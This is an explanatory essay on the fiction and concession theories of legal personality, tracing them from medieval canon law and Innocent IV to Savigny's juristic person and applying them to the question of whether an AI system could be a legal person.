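# Fiction and concession theories of legal personality applied to AI

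## Legal persons, natural and artificial

The fiction theory and the concession theory are two accounts of how something that is not a human being can be a person in law. Jurists developed them to explain bodies such as monasteries, towns and companies, and writers on AI now draw on both in arguing over whether an AI system could be a legal person. In this debate, "person" means a position in a legal system, not a mind or a being that matters morally. An ordinary company is the easiest example of what that position involves.

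Suppose four people set up a delivery company. The company owns a van and has signed a contract with a bakery to carry bread to shops every morning. When the van scrapes a parked car, the car's owner sues the company. The four shareholders are not parties to the contract or the lawsuit. None of them owns even a quarter of the van, and a shareholder who drove off with it for good would be taking the company's property. If the bakery fails to pay, the company has the claim. If the four sell their shares to strangers, the company still owns the van and remains a party to the contract and the lawsuit.

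A legal person is anything that a legal system treats as able to hold rights or duties of its own. A delivery company is a legal person, but its van is not, even though the law requires the van to have insurance and working brakes, because those duties fall on the company. "Legal personality" and "legal personhood" both name this status. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) defines it similarly, as the capacity to bear rights and duties within a legal system. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, lists what the status usually includes: a legal person can own property, acquire rights and owe obligations, enter contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name.

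Legal persons do not all have the same rights. A company, for example, cannot vote or marry. In *Should AIs be people too?*, an essay against AI personhood for the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) contrasts the "thin" personhood of companies and rivers with the "thick" personhood of human citizens, and treats free speech as part of the thick kind. This division fits Europe better than the United States, where the Supreme Court has struck down limits on companies' election spending as a breach of the companies' own freedom of speech.

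Jurists also disagree about how much it takes to be a legal person. The legal philosopher Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, reports that until recently almost everyone gave some version of the definition above, which requires very little. In 2014, a New York court required both rights and duties when it refused to treat a chimpanzee as a legal person. Kurki points out that this test would awkwardly exclude babies, who cannot bear legal responsibilities. He proposes that a legal person holds a large bundle of rights and duties, with no sharp line where the bundle becomes large enough. The choice of definition makes no difference for companies and human adults, since they pass every test, but it matters for one of the supposed AI persons below.

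A natural person is a human being regarded as a legal person. In modern legal systems, a child has this status automatically from birth. At two weeks old she can own a house, and if a builder damages it, someone can sue the builder in her name, although she cannot bring the claim herself. Kurki calls her position passive legal personhood, and uses "active" for the position of an adult, who can sign, sue and be held responsible in person. Something can therefore hold rights without being able to use them, provided that someone else can act for it.

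An artificial person is a legal person that is not a human being. Lawyers also call it a juristic or juridical person. The delivery company is one, and so are universities, cities and states. New Zealand has given a river this status, and some Indian temples have it too. An AI system that became a legal person would also be an artificial person, because it is not human.

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), a working paper against AI personhood, separates "natural" from "juristic" personhood by the reason for it. An entity has natural personhood because it intrinsically deserves rights, and juristic personhood because treating it as a person is practical. Under these definitions one can ask whether a conscious AI would qualify for natural personhood, whereas in ordinary legal usage it would be an artificial person with an unusually strong moral case.

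### The two theories and their main rival

Under the fiction theory, whose best-known exponent is the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny, only human beings are really persons. A delivery company is not one, but the law treats it as if it were, so that it can own a van and be held liable if the van scrapes a car.

Under the concession theory, an artificial person exists only by permission or grant of the state. Founders can pool their money and choose a name, but they have no company until an act of the state creates one.

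The main rival is Otto von Gierke's real-entity theory, on which organised groups exist as persons before the law recognises them.

The fiction theory concerns what a company is, and the concession theory concerns where it comes from, but surveys often group the two together. The standard list that Kurki describes has a single entry for the "grant (or concession or fiction) theory", and Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, treats them as one family, which traces the company to the will of the legislature.

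### Grant and recognition

Much of the disagreement between these theories is about the difference between granting a status, which creates it, and recognising a status that the recogniser takes to exist already.

Most countries register both births and companies. A newborn girl is a legal person before her parents register her birth, and she remains one if the record is lost. On the concession theory, by contrast, registering a company creates a legal person. When four people register a delivery company, a bakery that could previously contract only with them as individuals can contract with the company itself. Real-entity theorists see company registration as more like birth registration, because the four had already formed a working group with its own aims and its own way of making decisions, which the state then recorded.

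Whether registration is a grant or a recognition affects whom a refusal can wrong. If it is a grant, a refusal wrongs no company, because no company exists yet. The founders may have a good complaint of their own, especially if they met all the conditions. If registration is recognition, a refusal can wrong the group itself, because the state has ignored a status the group already had. Most of the dispute about whether an AI could be entitled to personhood is this same disagreement, applied to an AI system instead of a group.

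Legal writers use the word "recognition" confusingly, both for acknowledging a status that already exists and for granting a new one. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights uses it in the first sense when it gives everyone a right to "recognition everywhere as a person before the law", since it presupposes a human being with a status to acknowledge. When Chesterman writes that for companies recognition "remains in the gift of the state", he is describing a grant. The American argument over judges has the same ambiguity. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, the main effect of recent state bans is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood, and the reason for worrying about judges is that in a common-law system they can arguably make law. A judge who made law to this effect would be granting personhood, even if the judgment called it recognition.

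### An AI as a person, an AI-run company, an AI as a tool

Suppose software takes over the delivery business. It accepts orders, sets prices, plans routes and steers the van. The business could operate this way under three different legal arrangements, which writers on AI personhood often conflate.

In the first arrangement, the software is a tool that the company's human directors use to run the business. When the software accepts the bakery's order, the company has a contract, just as if an employee had typed the reply. Chesterman compares the software to a pen, whose slips bind the writer. He notes that statutes such as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for American states, already make such contracts valid without making the machine a person.

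An AI-run company is a company whose decisions an AI system makes. The company is still the legal person, even if no human has looked at its accounts for a year. It owns the van, has the contract with the bakery, and is the defendant when the owner of the scraped car sues. The software has no property or obligations. If a rival product replaced it, the company would still have the same van, contract and lawsuit, just as it did when the shareholders changed.

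If an AI system were itself a legal person, no company would need to exist. The software would own the van and be a party to the contract with the bakery, and a court could order it to pay for the scratched paint out of its own money.

So the test is who owns the van, however clever the software is and however much it decides. In May 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a draft law that would create what PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) describes as a new corporate category for AI-operated businesses. Under this plan, the company would own the property, not the AI that runs it. Brakel nevertheless opens by asking whether an AI should be able to own property, sign contracts or sue, observes that a growing number of organisations and political institutions say yes, and gives Milei's "non-human corporations" as the first example.

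Hoel and Aguirre speak of personhood granted "directly or by proxy". They think that an entity now under discussion in Delaware, with an AI agent in sole charge, would in practice give the agent a corporation's rights. This may well be right as a description of power. An AI that controls a company also controls its property, and if no human has the authority to replace the AI, the company's ownership starts to look like a formality. But that ownership still matters in law, because the AI has no claim to the remaining assets when a court winds the company up.

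Lawyers commonly sort AI systems in commerce into tools, representatives and legal persons, where a representative is something like an employee who signs for the firm. Kurki objects that this classification conflates two matters of degree. The first is how far the AI has rights and duties separate from anyone else's. It could have none, a set that its owner can revoke, or a set that nobody can revoke. The second is how far the law treats the AI as an actor in its own right. A legal system might, for example, let the software make contracts but allow a human to cancel them afterwards. Software with a revocable fund to pay for accidents would not fit neatly into any of the three categories. A legislature that wanted to experiment could choose among many arrangements short of full personality.

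### The position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no known legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, though there are a few apparent exceptions. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had given citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot from Hanson Robotics, and Tokyo's Shibuya district gave "residency" to a chatbot with the persona of a seven-year-old boy. Chesterman calls these gestures publicity stunts. Kurki takes a similar view of Sophia's citizenship because there is no evidence that it has legal effects. In the same year the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, but the Law Commission notes that nothing further came of the request.

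A Virginia statute gives a delivery robot on a pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". The philosopher David Gunkel reads this literally. If he is right, and if having any right or duty is enough for legal personality, these robots are already legal persons. Kurki reads the clause as shorthand for applying the pedestrian rules without restating them, and he observes that the same statute gives rights to bicycles. He adds that a driver who crushed one of these robots would presumably compensate its owner and not the robot. Reading the statute literally and treating any right or duty as enough would make bicycles legal persons too, so at least one of those assumptions is probably wrong.

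Recent statements of the law also treat AI systems as lacking legal personality. The law firm Freshfields reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, published its final statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026. The panel reasons from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so responsibility has to fall on someone else. For the United States, AI Frontiers describes AI systems as lacking rights and responsibilities under existing law, and Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states that expressly prohibit AI personhood. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* treats legal rights for AI as likely in some jurisdictions but still to come. Hoel (2026) likewise wrote on 2 December, in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*,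 that a substantial push for AI personhood would begin soon.

Most of this evidence is British or American, and it is hard to prove that no legal system in the world has granted personhood to an AI. Still, a real grant would probably be reported widely, since both those who want AI personhood and those who fear it would have good reason to cite it.

### The view and its two questions

Under the fiction and concession theories, an AI system is not a natural person, because it is not a human being, and it can become an artificial person only if the state makes it one. The legislature may therefore decide as it sees fit whether AI systems become persons, and until it decides, no AI has a legal personality that it, or anyone on its behalf, can claim. Much official and academic writing works from an assumption close to this. The Law Commission calls legal personality "a creation of legal systems",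 and Chesterman holds that most states could confer it on AI but none is obliged to.

The concession theory raises two questions. The first is whether an AI system could become a legal person without a grant, for instance because a court found that it already was one. The second is whether a claim made without a grant makes sense, which depends partly on the claim. A lawyer who told a court that the delivery software already owned the van would be asserting an existing legal status and, on this view, would be mistaken. A campaigner who told a legislature that it ought to let the software own a van could accept the concession theory, because the campaigner would be arguing for a change in the law.

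## The feigned person of medieval canon law

Historians usually trace the fiction theory to canon law, the law of the medieval Church. Canon lawyers dealt constantly with owners that were not human beings. A cathedral chapter, the body of clergy attached to a cathedral, could hold the same land for centuries as its members died and others replaced them. When monasteries sued their neighbours, somebody had to swear the oaths, and when a monastery did wrong, somebody had to take the punishment. The lawyers called any such body a *universitas*, a word that also covered towns and guilds.

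Pope Alexander III (reigned 1159–1181) received a complaint about a priest, recorded only as F., who wanted to enter a monastery. The abbot and monks told F. that their custom was to charge thirty shillings, and he paid ten to the abbot and twenty towards the community's keep. This was simony, the sale of a spiritual benefit, and by the monks' own account the whole house practised it. Alexander told the bishop of Trent to establish the facts and, if the story was true, to suspend the abbot and the senior monks and have the money returned. Viejo-Ximénez (2022) points out in *La tradición canónica sobre la responsabilidad penal de universitates y collegia* that the accusation was against a community but the penalty fell on particular men.

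For general rules the canon lawyers turned to Roman law, above all to the Digest, the collection of extracts from Roman jurists that the emperor Justinian had ordered in the sixth century. In the introduction to his translation of Gierke's *Political Theories of the Middle Age* (1900), the English historian F. W. Maitland notes that no passage in the Digest directly calls a corporate body a person, still less a feigned one. The passages on wrongdoing also seemed to conflict. The jurist Ulpian asked what townspeople could do by fraud, apparently expecting the answer "nothing". He allowed a victim to sue the townspeople if they had gained from fraud by the people who managed their affairs, but a victim of fraud by the town councillors had to sue the councillors themselves. Yet he also wrote that the remedy for threats applied whether an individual, a people, a council or a college had made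 them.

### What Innocent IV wrote

Sinibaldo Fieschi taught canon law before he became Pope Innocent IV in 1243. The usual account of his view of corporations combines passages from different works and includes a claim about the soul that is not his. In this account, he declared at the Council of Lyon in 1245 that a corporation is a fictitious person, or *persona ficta*, with no soul, and therefore could not be excommunicated. The account makes him a useful authority even for opponents of AI personhood such as Hoel and Aguirre.

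The idea of the feigned person comes from a comment about oaths. In his commentary on the collection of papal rulings that Gregory IX had issued in 1234, in the part on witnesses, Innocent discussed whether a college, meaning an organised body of clergy, could swear through a representative. An oath binds the conscience of the person who takes it, so using a substitute is awkward, but so is bringing an entire monastery to court. Innocent accepted the substitute because a college "is feigned to be one person" (*fingatur una persona*). In the Latin, the phrase is in a subordinate clause that gives the reason for a rule of procedure, and Innocent did not explain there what colleges really are.

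Innocent forbade judges by law to excommunicate a corporate body or college, and told them to excommunicate only the guilty members. Excommunication cut a Christian off from the sacraments and from the company of other Christians. Viejo-Ximénez dates the decree to 21 April 1246, nine months after the council closed. According to Daily Catholic's *First Council of Lyons* (2017), Innocent issued one collection of laws on 25 August 1245 and another on 21 April 1246, so the ban probably belongs to the second collection rather than to the council's own decrees.

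The ban was meant to keep innocent people from suffering, a concern much older than Innocent himself. In 427 a young bishop called Auxilius excommunicated a count and his whole household. Augustine of Hippo wrote to him that he could find no justification for punishing a son's soul for his father's sin, or a wife's for her husband's. A baby born into the household during the excommunication might even die unbaptised. Gratian included the letter in his twelfth-century textbook, which became the foundation of canon law, and every later canonist knew it.

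Around 1215 Johannes Teutonicus, who wrote the standard commentary on Gratian, added that if a judge could excommunicate a church, it would stay excommunicated after all its clergy had died and been replaced, because it would still be the same church. The new clergy would carry the penalty for a crime committed before they arrived, unless their predecessors had asked for absolution. Johannes thought this absurd. A related note, probably also his, cites a Roman jurist's remark that a ship remains the same ship when its planks have been replaced. Johannes thus reached the ban's conclusion a generation before Innocent, without using a feigned person. His argument relied on the church outlasting its members, as the delivery company outlasted its first shareholders.

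The argument that a corporate body has no soul appears in the work of William Durand, a French expert on procedure who died in 1296. He reasoned that excommunication binds the soul, so a body without one cannot be excommunicated. From this he concluded that such a body neither does wrong nor suffers punishment. The first step is sound if one accepts his account of excommunication, but the second does not follow, because a body that cannot be excommunicated might still be guilty, and a court might still fine it. Durand himself acknowledged that the decree gives a different reason for the ban. His remark about souls is a later lawyer's explanation of a rule that Innocent had made to protect individual people.

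### What the fiction allowed

Treating a college as one person let a single representative swear for it and helped distinguish corporate property from partnership property. Maitland credits Innocent with stating clearly that a *universitas* is a person, whereas a partnership, or *societas*, is only a collective name for the partners. If three merchants buy a barn as partners, each owns part of it. If a chapter owns the barn, none of its canons owns any part, so a canon who leaves has no share to take.

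Innocent wrote that a corporate body could not be accused or punished for an offence, only the people who had committed it. In the same comment, he allowed civil claims and monetary penalties against the body for the wrongs of those who governed it. If an abbot sent his servants to seize a neighbour's cattle, the abbot would answer for the crime and risk excommunication, and the monastery would have to pay. In his introduction to Gierke, Maitland says Innocent proclaimed that a corporation could commit "neither sin nor delict", a delict being a wrong that gives the victim a claim. That summary is right only if the monastery pays for its abbot's delict and not its own, since the victim could still claim on the monastery's funds.

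Some of the resistance to the idea of corporate crime was procedural. Johannes pointed out that a corporate body has to defend itself through an agent, which the rules of criminal trials did not allow. A change in procedure would have removed this obstacle without anyone changing their mind about fictions. The need for an agent continued to shape canon law, and the Church's code of 1917 still put corporate persons on the same footing as minors, who also act through others.

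Innocent's ban on excommunicating a corporate body left popes free to punish communities with an interdict, which stopped church services in a place or for a group. In 1176 Alexander III threatened the lands of Henry II of England with one unless Henry returned the French king's children within forty days. Only the baptism of infants and the last communion of the dying would have continued, and Henry's subjects would have gone without the rest because of something their king had done. According to Viejo-Ximénez, nobody has formally repealed the ban, yet canon law kept other corporate penalties until the code of 1983.

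Many lawyers also thought that a corporate body could be guilty. Bernardus Compostellanus, who taught at Bologna and died in 1217, answered Johannes by adding a word to Ulpian, so that townspeople cannot *easily* commit fraud. He saw no reason why a body could not intend a wrong, provided that its members were not infants or the like, and he observed that people often accused chapters and city councils, and that judges excommunicated them. Accursius, the leading commentator on Roman law, likewise took Ulpian's question to mean that corporate fraud is rare but possible. He wrote that getting a whole town to agree is hard, but that it can happen once the bell has summoned the council, because the council's acts count as the acts of all.

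This reply has some force against the fiction because Accursius located the town's will in a procedure, a proper summons followed by a decision, so he did not need to find a soul for it. Bartholomew of Brescia, who revised the standard commentary on Gratian before his death in 1258, included Bernardus's correction, and the official Roman edition of 1582 printed it in the margin. Innocent's view that only individuals commit crimes was therefore one opinion among several, and the most widely copied commentary qualified it.

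### Permission from above

The concession theory has a separate root in Roman rules about who could form an association. The jurist Gaius explains in the Digest that people may not freely form a college or similar body, because statutes, decrees of the senate and imperial orders restrict it. The law permitted a few kinds, including companies that collected public taxes or mined gold and silver, and the bakers' college at Rome. A permitted body could have common property, a common chest and an agent to act for it.

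The Roman rules against unlawful colleges were rules of public order and did not imply that an association was imaginary. Emperors who broke up such colleges presumably thought they could cause trouble. Medieval lawyers read Gaius to mean that a body needed an authority's approval to have common funds, a seal and a representative, and that the authority could revoke this privilege. Popes claimed a similar power over religious life. In 1215, the Fourth Lateran Council forbade anyone to found a new religious order and told would-be founders to adopt an approved rule.

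A ruler's power to forbid associations does not imply that he creates the ones he allows. Lawyers needed a further premise to reach that conclusion, and Maitland found it stated bluntly by Lucas de Penna, a fourteenth-century jurist. Lucas listed sixty-seven prerogatives of the emperor, and the fifty-ninth was that only the prince can feign what is not so in truth. If a corporate body is a person only by fiction, it follows that only the prince can make one. Maitland describes this as how the fiction theory leads into the concession theory. He also says that Innocent spoke the decisive word on the point, but the words he quotes about a monopoly on fictions are those of Lucas. Innocent's comment on oaths does not mention a ruler's permission.

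Thirteenth-century lawyers also ascribed extraordinary powers to the pope, including an ability to create from nothing. Menzinger, in *Theological or Legal Fiction?*, discusses a 1961 essay in which the historian Ernst Kantorowicz saw in these powers the start of medieval thought's liberation from the rule of nature. The essay is about the sovereignty of the artist, so it is weak evidence about corporations. But it shows that canon lawyers were familiar with the idea that an office-holder could make something by declaring it, and a lawyer who had accepted that idea for other purposes would not have found Lucas's prerogative strange.

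The combined doctrine was useful to rulers because, if groups could hold property securely only as a *universitas* and only the prince could create one, he could decide which groups would last. Lawyers softened this in practice. Maitland reports that by the eighteenth century most experts in Roman law still required the state's consent in principle, but thought that certain Roman texts had already given general consent to harmless kinds of association.

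### Did Innocent have a fiction theory?

Gierke regarded Innocent IV as the father of the fiction theory, and Maitland passed this reading on to English readers. In it, Innocent was a great lawyer who found the idea that others had looked for in the Roman texts without success. The idea suited the head of a Church that was turning into an absolute monarchy. It also suited canonists, whose typical corporation was a cathedral or collegiate church rather than a self-governing town. *Legal Pluralism from History to Theory and Back* (Conte, 2023) places Gierke's work on medieval institutions among German efforts to describe the state as plural, against the absolute supremacy of state-made law. Gierke therefore had a stake in this history, since a pope who had reduced living groups to fictions made a good opponent for the real-entity theory. That is a reason to check his reading, though it does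 not make the reading wrong.

Later scholars complained that it rested on too little evidence. Żurowski (1965), in *Ewolucja pojęcia kary właściwej dla zbiorowości*, a history of collective punishment in canon law, objects that writers had drawn general conclusions from a few quotations, some borrowed from earlier authors. The historian Stephan Kuttner had made a similar criticism in 1955, arguing that scholars had not always read Innocent's remarks on the feigned person in context. Eschmann (1946), in *Studies on the Notion of Society in St. Thomas Aquinas*, had gone back to the decree on excommunication, and Viejo-Ximénez cites his work among studies showing that Innocent dealt with corporate guilt in more than one place.

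Part of the disagreement is over the verb *fingere*, which can mean to pretend, to shape or to imagine. If Innocent meant that lawyers pretend a college is a person, he was implying that it is not one. But he may have meant that they imagine its many members as one for the purposes of a lawsuit, a technique that leaves open what the college is. Koessler (1949) uses this second sense in his title, *The Person in Imagination or Persona Ficta of the Corporation*. The context also favours it, since Innocent only had to explain why one man could swear an oath for many.

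Gierke's side has better evidence than the comment on oaths. Żurowski quotes Innocent as calling it "impossible" that a corporate body should do wrong (*impossibile quod universitas delinquat*). Innocent would not have needed to say that if he had thought only that collective punishment was unfair. He seems to have believed that a corporate body lacks something a wrongdoer must have, and so to have held a fiction theory, at least about guilt.

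The usual story is right that Innocent described a college as feigned to be one person, banned the excommunication of corporate bodies, and thought only individuals could commit crimes. But he did not derive the ban from the fiction, and the evidence that he traced every corporate body to a ruler's grant is weak. Six centuries later, Savigny built on these ideas to form a general theory that covers all artificial persons and holds that each begins with an act of the state.

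## Savigny's theory of the juristic person

Friedrich Carl von Savigny (1779–1861) taught Roman law in Berlin and led the historical school, which held that law grows out of a people's past and that legislators cannot simply invent it. He published his theory of artificial persons in the second volume of his *System of Modern Roman Law* (1840). By "modern Roman law" he meant the Roman rules that courts in much of Germany still applied where no local statute covered a case, so he was writing about existing towns and guilds as well as ancient ones. W. H. Rattigan's English translation appeared in 1884 as *Jural Relations*.

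Savigny makes his argument in two passages more than 200 pages apart. In section 60, at the start of the volume, he explains who is a person before any legislator has intervened. From section 85 on, he discusses juristic persons, his term for artificial persons. A reader who stopped after section 60 would think him much stricter about non-humans than he was.

### The human being, and two changes to the rule

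Savigny thought of private law as a way for free people to live side by side without getting in each other's way. Each person has an area in which their will rules independently of every other will, and legal rules mark the boundaries. The owner of a field, for example, decides what grows there, whatever the neighbour would prefer. Legal capacity (*Rechtsfähigkeit*) is the ability to have rights of this kind. Savigny separates it from the capacity to act, which is the ability to acquire rights or give them up by one's own decisions. An infant has legal capacity but not the capacity to act.

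Savigny writes that all law exists for the sake of the moral freedom inherent in each individual human being. For him, the original concept of a person must therefore coincide with that of a human being: "every individual human being, and only the individual human being, has legal capacity." Fleischer's history of the dispute between the fiction and real-entity theories, *Große Debatten im Gesellschaftsrecht* (2023), places this reasoning in the tradition of Kant's ethics.

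Savigny used "original" to describe the concept as it stands before positive law, the law in force in a particular society, alters it. He knew that neither half of the formula described Roman law, under which slaves were human beings without legal capacity and towns owned property.

*Deconstruction of the Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligence* (Stepanov, 2021) reports that positive law can alter either half of the formula. The law can deny capacity, wholly or in part, to some human beings, as Rome did to slaves. It can also transfer capacity to something outside the individual human being, which creates a juristic person. The words "only the individual human being" therefore describe a starting point rather than a limit on the legislature, and Savigny says in the same section that positive law may depart from it.

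The first alteration creates a difficulty for Savigny, because if the law can take capacity away from a human being, then human personality also seems to depend on the law. Gierke later used this point in criticizing Savigny.

### An owner assumed by the law

In section 85, Savigny takes up the second alteration, extending legal capacity to "artificial subjects assumed by mere fiction". He first defines a juristic person as a person that the law assumes only for legal purposes. After working out what such a person can have, he narrows the definition to an artificially assumed subject capable of holding property.

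Savigny rejected the earlier term "moral person", partly because it suggests a contrast with immoral people, but mainly because juristic persons have no connection with morality. This fits his argument in section 60. Because a town has no moral freedom, law does not exist for its sake, and its legal capacity needs another explanation. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, also credits Savigny with introducing *Rechtssubjekt*, "legal subject", as a single word for human beings and artificial persons. Under this term, a town and a human being have the same kind of legal position, although for different reasons.

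The tightened definition mentions property because Savigny allows a juristic person nothing else. In his account, property extends a person's power and so secures and enlarges free activity, and he thought this worked as well for a juristic person as for a human being. In *La influencia de Savigny en Bello en materia de personas jurídicas*, a study of Savigny's influence on the Chilean Civil Code, Hanisch Espíndola writes that a juristic person can have ownership, limited rights over other people's things, obligations and inheritances, but not the family relationships of marriage, paternal power, kinship and guardianship. For example, a town could inherit a house but could not become a child's guardian.

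Savigny also confined the theory to private law. When a town leases a meadow to a tenant, it acts as a juristic person in his sense, but its power to tax the tenant belongs to public law and needs a different explanation. In a short digest of Savigny's doctrine, Andrés Bello, who drafted the Chilean code, gave the Senate as an example of a purely political body, in contrast to bodies that own, contract and sue. Savigny's juristic person is therefore narrower than an artificial person in the usual modern sense, and does not include, for instance, the free-speech rights of American companies.

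### Corporations and foundations

The artificial owner takes two main forms, the corporation and the foundation. In a corporation, such as a town or a craftsmen's guild, the rights belong to what Savigny calls the ideal whole rather than to the members, even collectively, so every member can be replaced without affecting the corporation's unity. A foundation has no members. If a merchant leaves a fortune to endow a hospital, neither the patients nor the nurses own it. According to Hanisch Espíndola's summary, a foundation's existence is "more ideal" than a corporation's and rests on the general purpose assigned to it.

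In Savigny's theory, once the law has assumed an owner, the number of members matters little. He repeats the Roman rule that founding a voluntary corporation takes three members, but adds that it can continue with one. In 1888 the German Imperial Court held that a Prussian mining company survived when one man acquired all its shares, and cited the Roman text on corporations with a single remaining member. Gierke's theory suggested the opposite result, since one man is not a group. Fleischer counts the decision as a practical victory for Savigny, and later German courts reached the same result.

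### Why the state has to agree

Savigny holds that creating a juristic person requires the consent of the highest power in the state as well as the will of the founders. He insists that the main reason for requiring this consent is legal and independent of politics.

Savigny argues that a human being's bodily appearance shows his claim to legal capacity, so anyone who meets him, including a judge, can see that he has rights. When the law transfers that capacity by fiction to an ideal subject, there is no such visible sign, and only the will of the highest power can replace it. He reasons that if private people could create such subjects as they pleased, it would be extremely uncertain who had which rights, and dishonest people could take advantage.

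This argument rests on other people's need to know whom they are dealing with. Suppose three men tell a timber merchant that the buyer of his oak is the Brotherhood of St Anne, not any of them. He cannot see the Brotherhood. If it turns out not to exist, he does not know who owes him the money, and the three men have an incentive to deny its existence when the bill arrives. A public act of the state settles whether it exists. This is a good argument for having some reliable public sign that a juristic person exists, but it does not obviously require officials to choose which ones may exist.

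Savigny's political and economic reasons do support such a choice. Associations can be dangerous to the state, and foundations can lock up more and more wealth permanently. Savigny thought a state should not have to tolerate, for example, a rich foundation that somebody might endow to spread subversive or irreligious books. These reasons would apply even if everybody could easily identify every foundation. They are a nineteenth-century version of the Roman worry about unlawful colleges, and they depend much more on one's politics than the legal reason does.

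Savigny accepts tacit consent, which the state gives without a charter or statute when it knowingly tolerates a body and treats it in practice as a juristic person. The consent must still come from the highest power in the state, not from a neighbour or a contracting partner.

Savigny states the requirement for "every" juristic person, but some of his own examples do not meet it. In section 86, he separates juristic persons with a natural or necessary existence from those with an artificial or contingent one. The first group includes the state, its treasury (the state considered as an owner in private law), and towns and villages, many of which are older than the state around them. The second includes guilds and foundations, because they exist only by the choice of one or more individuals. Bello draws the conclusion more bluntly in his digest than Savigny did, writing that the inhabitants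 of a city form a juristic person that "exists of itself", without any legislative or governmental act to create it.

The two statements are hard to reconcile completely. Savigny was probably thinking of new foundations and associations when he wrote "every", since nobody applies to found a town that already exists. The exemption also fits his legal reason, because a town with walls and a market is nearly as visible as a human body, and nobody trading there doubts that it exists. But the exemption leaves a gap in the concession theory as its best-known exponent stated it, since on his account at least some artificial persons do not owe their existence to a grant.

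### An owner that cannot act

People usually acquire property through acts such as making a contract or taking delivery. Savigny writes in section 90 that acts presuppose a thinking and willing being, an individual human, which a juristic person is not. He calls this a contradiction, since the law assumes a subject that is capable of owning property but cannot meet the conditions for acquiring any.

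Savigny eases the difficulty by comparing juristic persons to young children and the insane, who have a milder version of it. They too have legal capacity without the capacity to act, so the law lets a guardian decide for them, an artificial arrangement called representation. A juristic person gets its representatives from its constitution, the rules that settle who may act for it. When a mayor signs a lease under those rules, the town becomes the landlord. Innocent IV had allowed a college to swear through a representative, and Savigny expanded that procedural convenience into a general account of how artificial persons act.

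The comparison is imperfect because a child's will is still developing, and her guardian normally answers to her when she comes of age. A town never reaches that point, and nobody will ever learn what it would have wanted apart from what its officers and citizens want. Savigny acknowledges this difference when he calls the contradiction in the human case the lesser one.

Savigny's view of wrongdoing follows from the same premise. In section 94 he argues that criminal law deals with the human being as a thinking, willing and feeling creature. A juristic person is merely something that has property, so it lies outside criminal law altogether. Private law can attribute a representative's will to the body he represents, but Savigny denies that criminal law may do so. In his view, the crimes people attribute to a corporation are always the crimes of its members or managers. Likewise, if a guardian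 commits a robbery to enrich his ward, no one would hang the ward.

In private law, Savigny holds that a juristic person cannot commit a delict itself but must hand back whatever it has gained from one. Ulpian gave this rule for townspeople whose managers had committed fraud. A juristic person is also liable for its representatives' bad faith or carelessness in carrying out a contract, because the contract is its own and the fault cannot be separated from the contract. A town whose steward knowingly delivers rotten grain would have to compensate the buyer. If the steward broke a stranger's arm in a fight on the way, the stranger would have to sue the steward, because the town gained nothing.

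German law did not keep this restriction. Fleischer notes that the Civil Code, in force from 1900, settled that juristic persons can be liable for wrongs. Its drafters adopted this rule and left the question of what a juristic person is to scholars. Part of Savigny's conclusion about wrongs was evidently separable from the rest of his theory, since legislators could drop it and keep the juristic person.

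### What the fiction is about

Most later writers have taken Savigny to mean that an artificial person is imaginary. Gierke compared it to a scarecrow dressed up as a human being. Bello read Savigny similarly but approvingly, and article 545 of the Chilean code defines a juristic person as "a fictitious person" capable of exercising rights, contracting obligations and having representatives. The Brazilian jurist Augusto Teixeira de Freitas objected that there was no fiction at all. All three had reason to read Savigny as making a claim about what exists, since he writes "mere fiction" and says that a corporation cannot think or will.

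The German jurist Werner Flume challenged this reading in a 1978 essay and a 1983 book. In Flume's view, Savigny asks what the law does with the thing that has the quality of being a juristic person, and never asks whether that thing is real. Fleischer agrees, and describes Savigny's "fiction" as a reference to legal consequences, in that the law applies to a town's property the consequences it attaches to human owners. He also borrows Daniel Damler's remark that being uninterested in a phenomenon is different from denying that it exists.

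Some details in Savigny's text favour Flume. Savigny says that towns exist naturally and are often older than the state, which he would hardly have said if he thought they were imaginary. In a footnote reported by Hanisch Espíndola, he also compares the juristic person to a figure in the Roman law of inheritance. Roman magistrates sometimes gave a dead man's estate to someone who was not his heir under the strict civil law, and treated that person as if he were. Savigny calls the juristic person a fictitious person in the same way that this recipient was a fictitious heir. The recipient and the estate were real, and only his status as heir was fictitious.

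Flume's reading is persuasive about groups, but it does not defend Savigny against all of Gierke's criticisms. For Savigny, a guild exists and has members who meet and vote, but the guild itself never wills anything. When its officers decide, the law counts their will as the guild's, which Savigny also calls a fiction. Gierke believed that an organised group had a will of its own, so he and Savigny did disagree on this point.

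Savigny is still a fiction theorist on Flume's reading, because the fiction theory is compatible with believing that the town behind the legal form is real. Savigny denied that the town is a person in the original sense, because it has no moral freedom of its own.

### Whether a machine would fit

The *System* does not discuss share companies or machines. Prussia had introduced the share company for railways in 1838, but Savigny discussed "industrial corporations" only in 1853, in a book on obligations. Fleischer reports that scholars still disagree about whether he counted them as juristic persons. Hans Kiefner thinks he did not, and Flume thinks he did. Applying the theory even to an ordinary company therefore extends it beyond the examples from which Savigny built it, and applying it to software extends it further, though his wording still gives fairly definite answers.

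A machine is not a person in the original sense, because the formula of section 60 covers only human beings. Savigny derives capacity from moral freedom, which he assumes without argument belongs to human beings. Someone who believed that a machine had moral freedom could therefore argue that Savigny's reasoning covers it, even though his formula does not. But this would revise Savigny's theory, and it would require defending a claim about freedom that he never considered.

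The first alteration has no bearing on machines, since it only takes capacity away from human beings. The second could admit them, because Savigny allows positive law to transfer capacity to something outside the individual human being, and in that sentence he doesn't restrict what that something can be. Stepanov concludes that neither Savigny's approach nor that of his more Hegelian successors could treat things, among which he includes animals and AI, as subjects of law. This is right about original persons but does not follow for artificial ones, because Savigny counts a foundation as a juristic person even though it has no will either.

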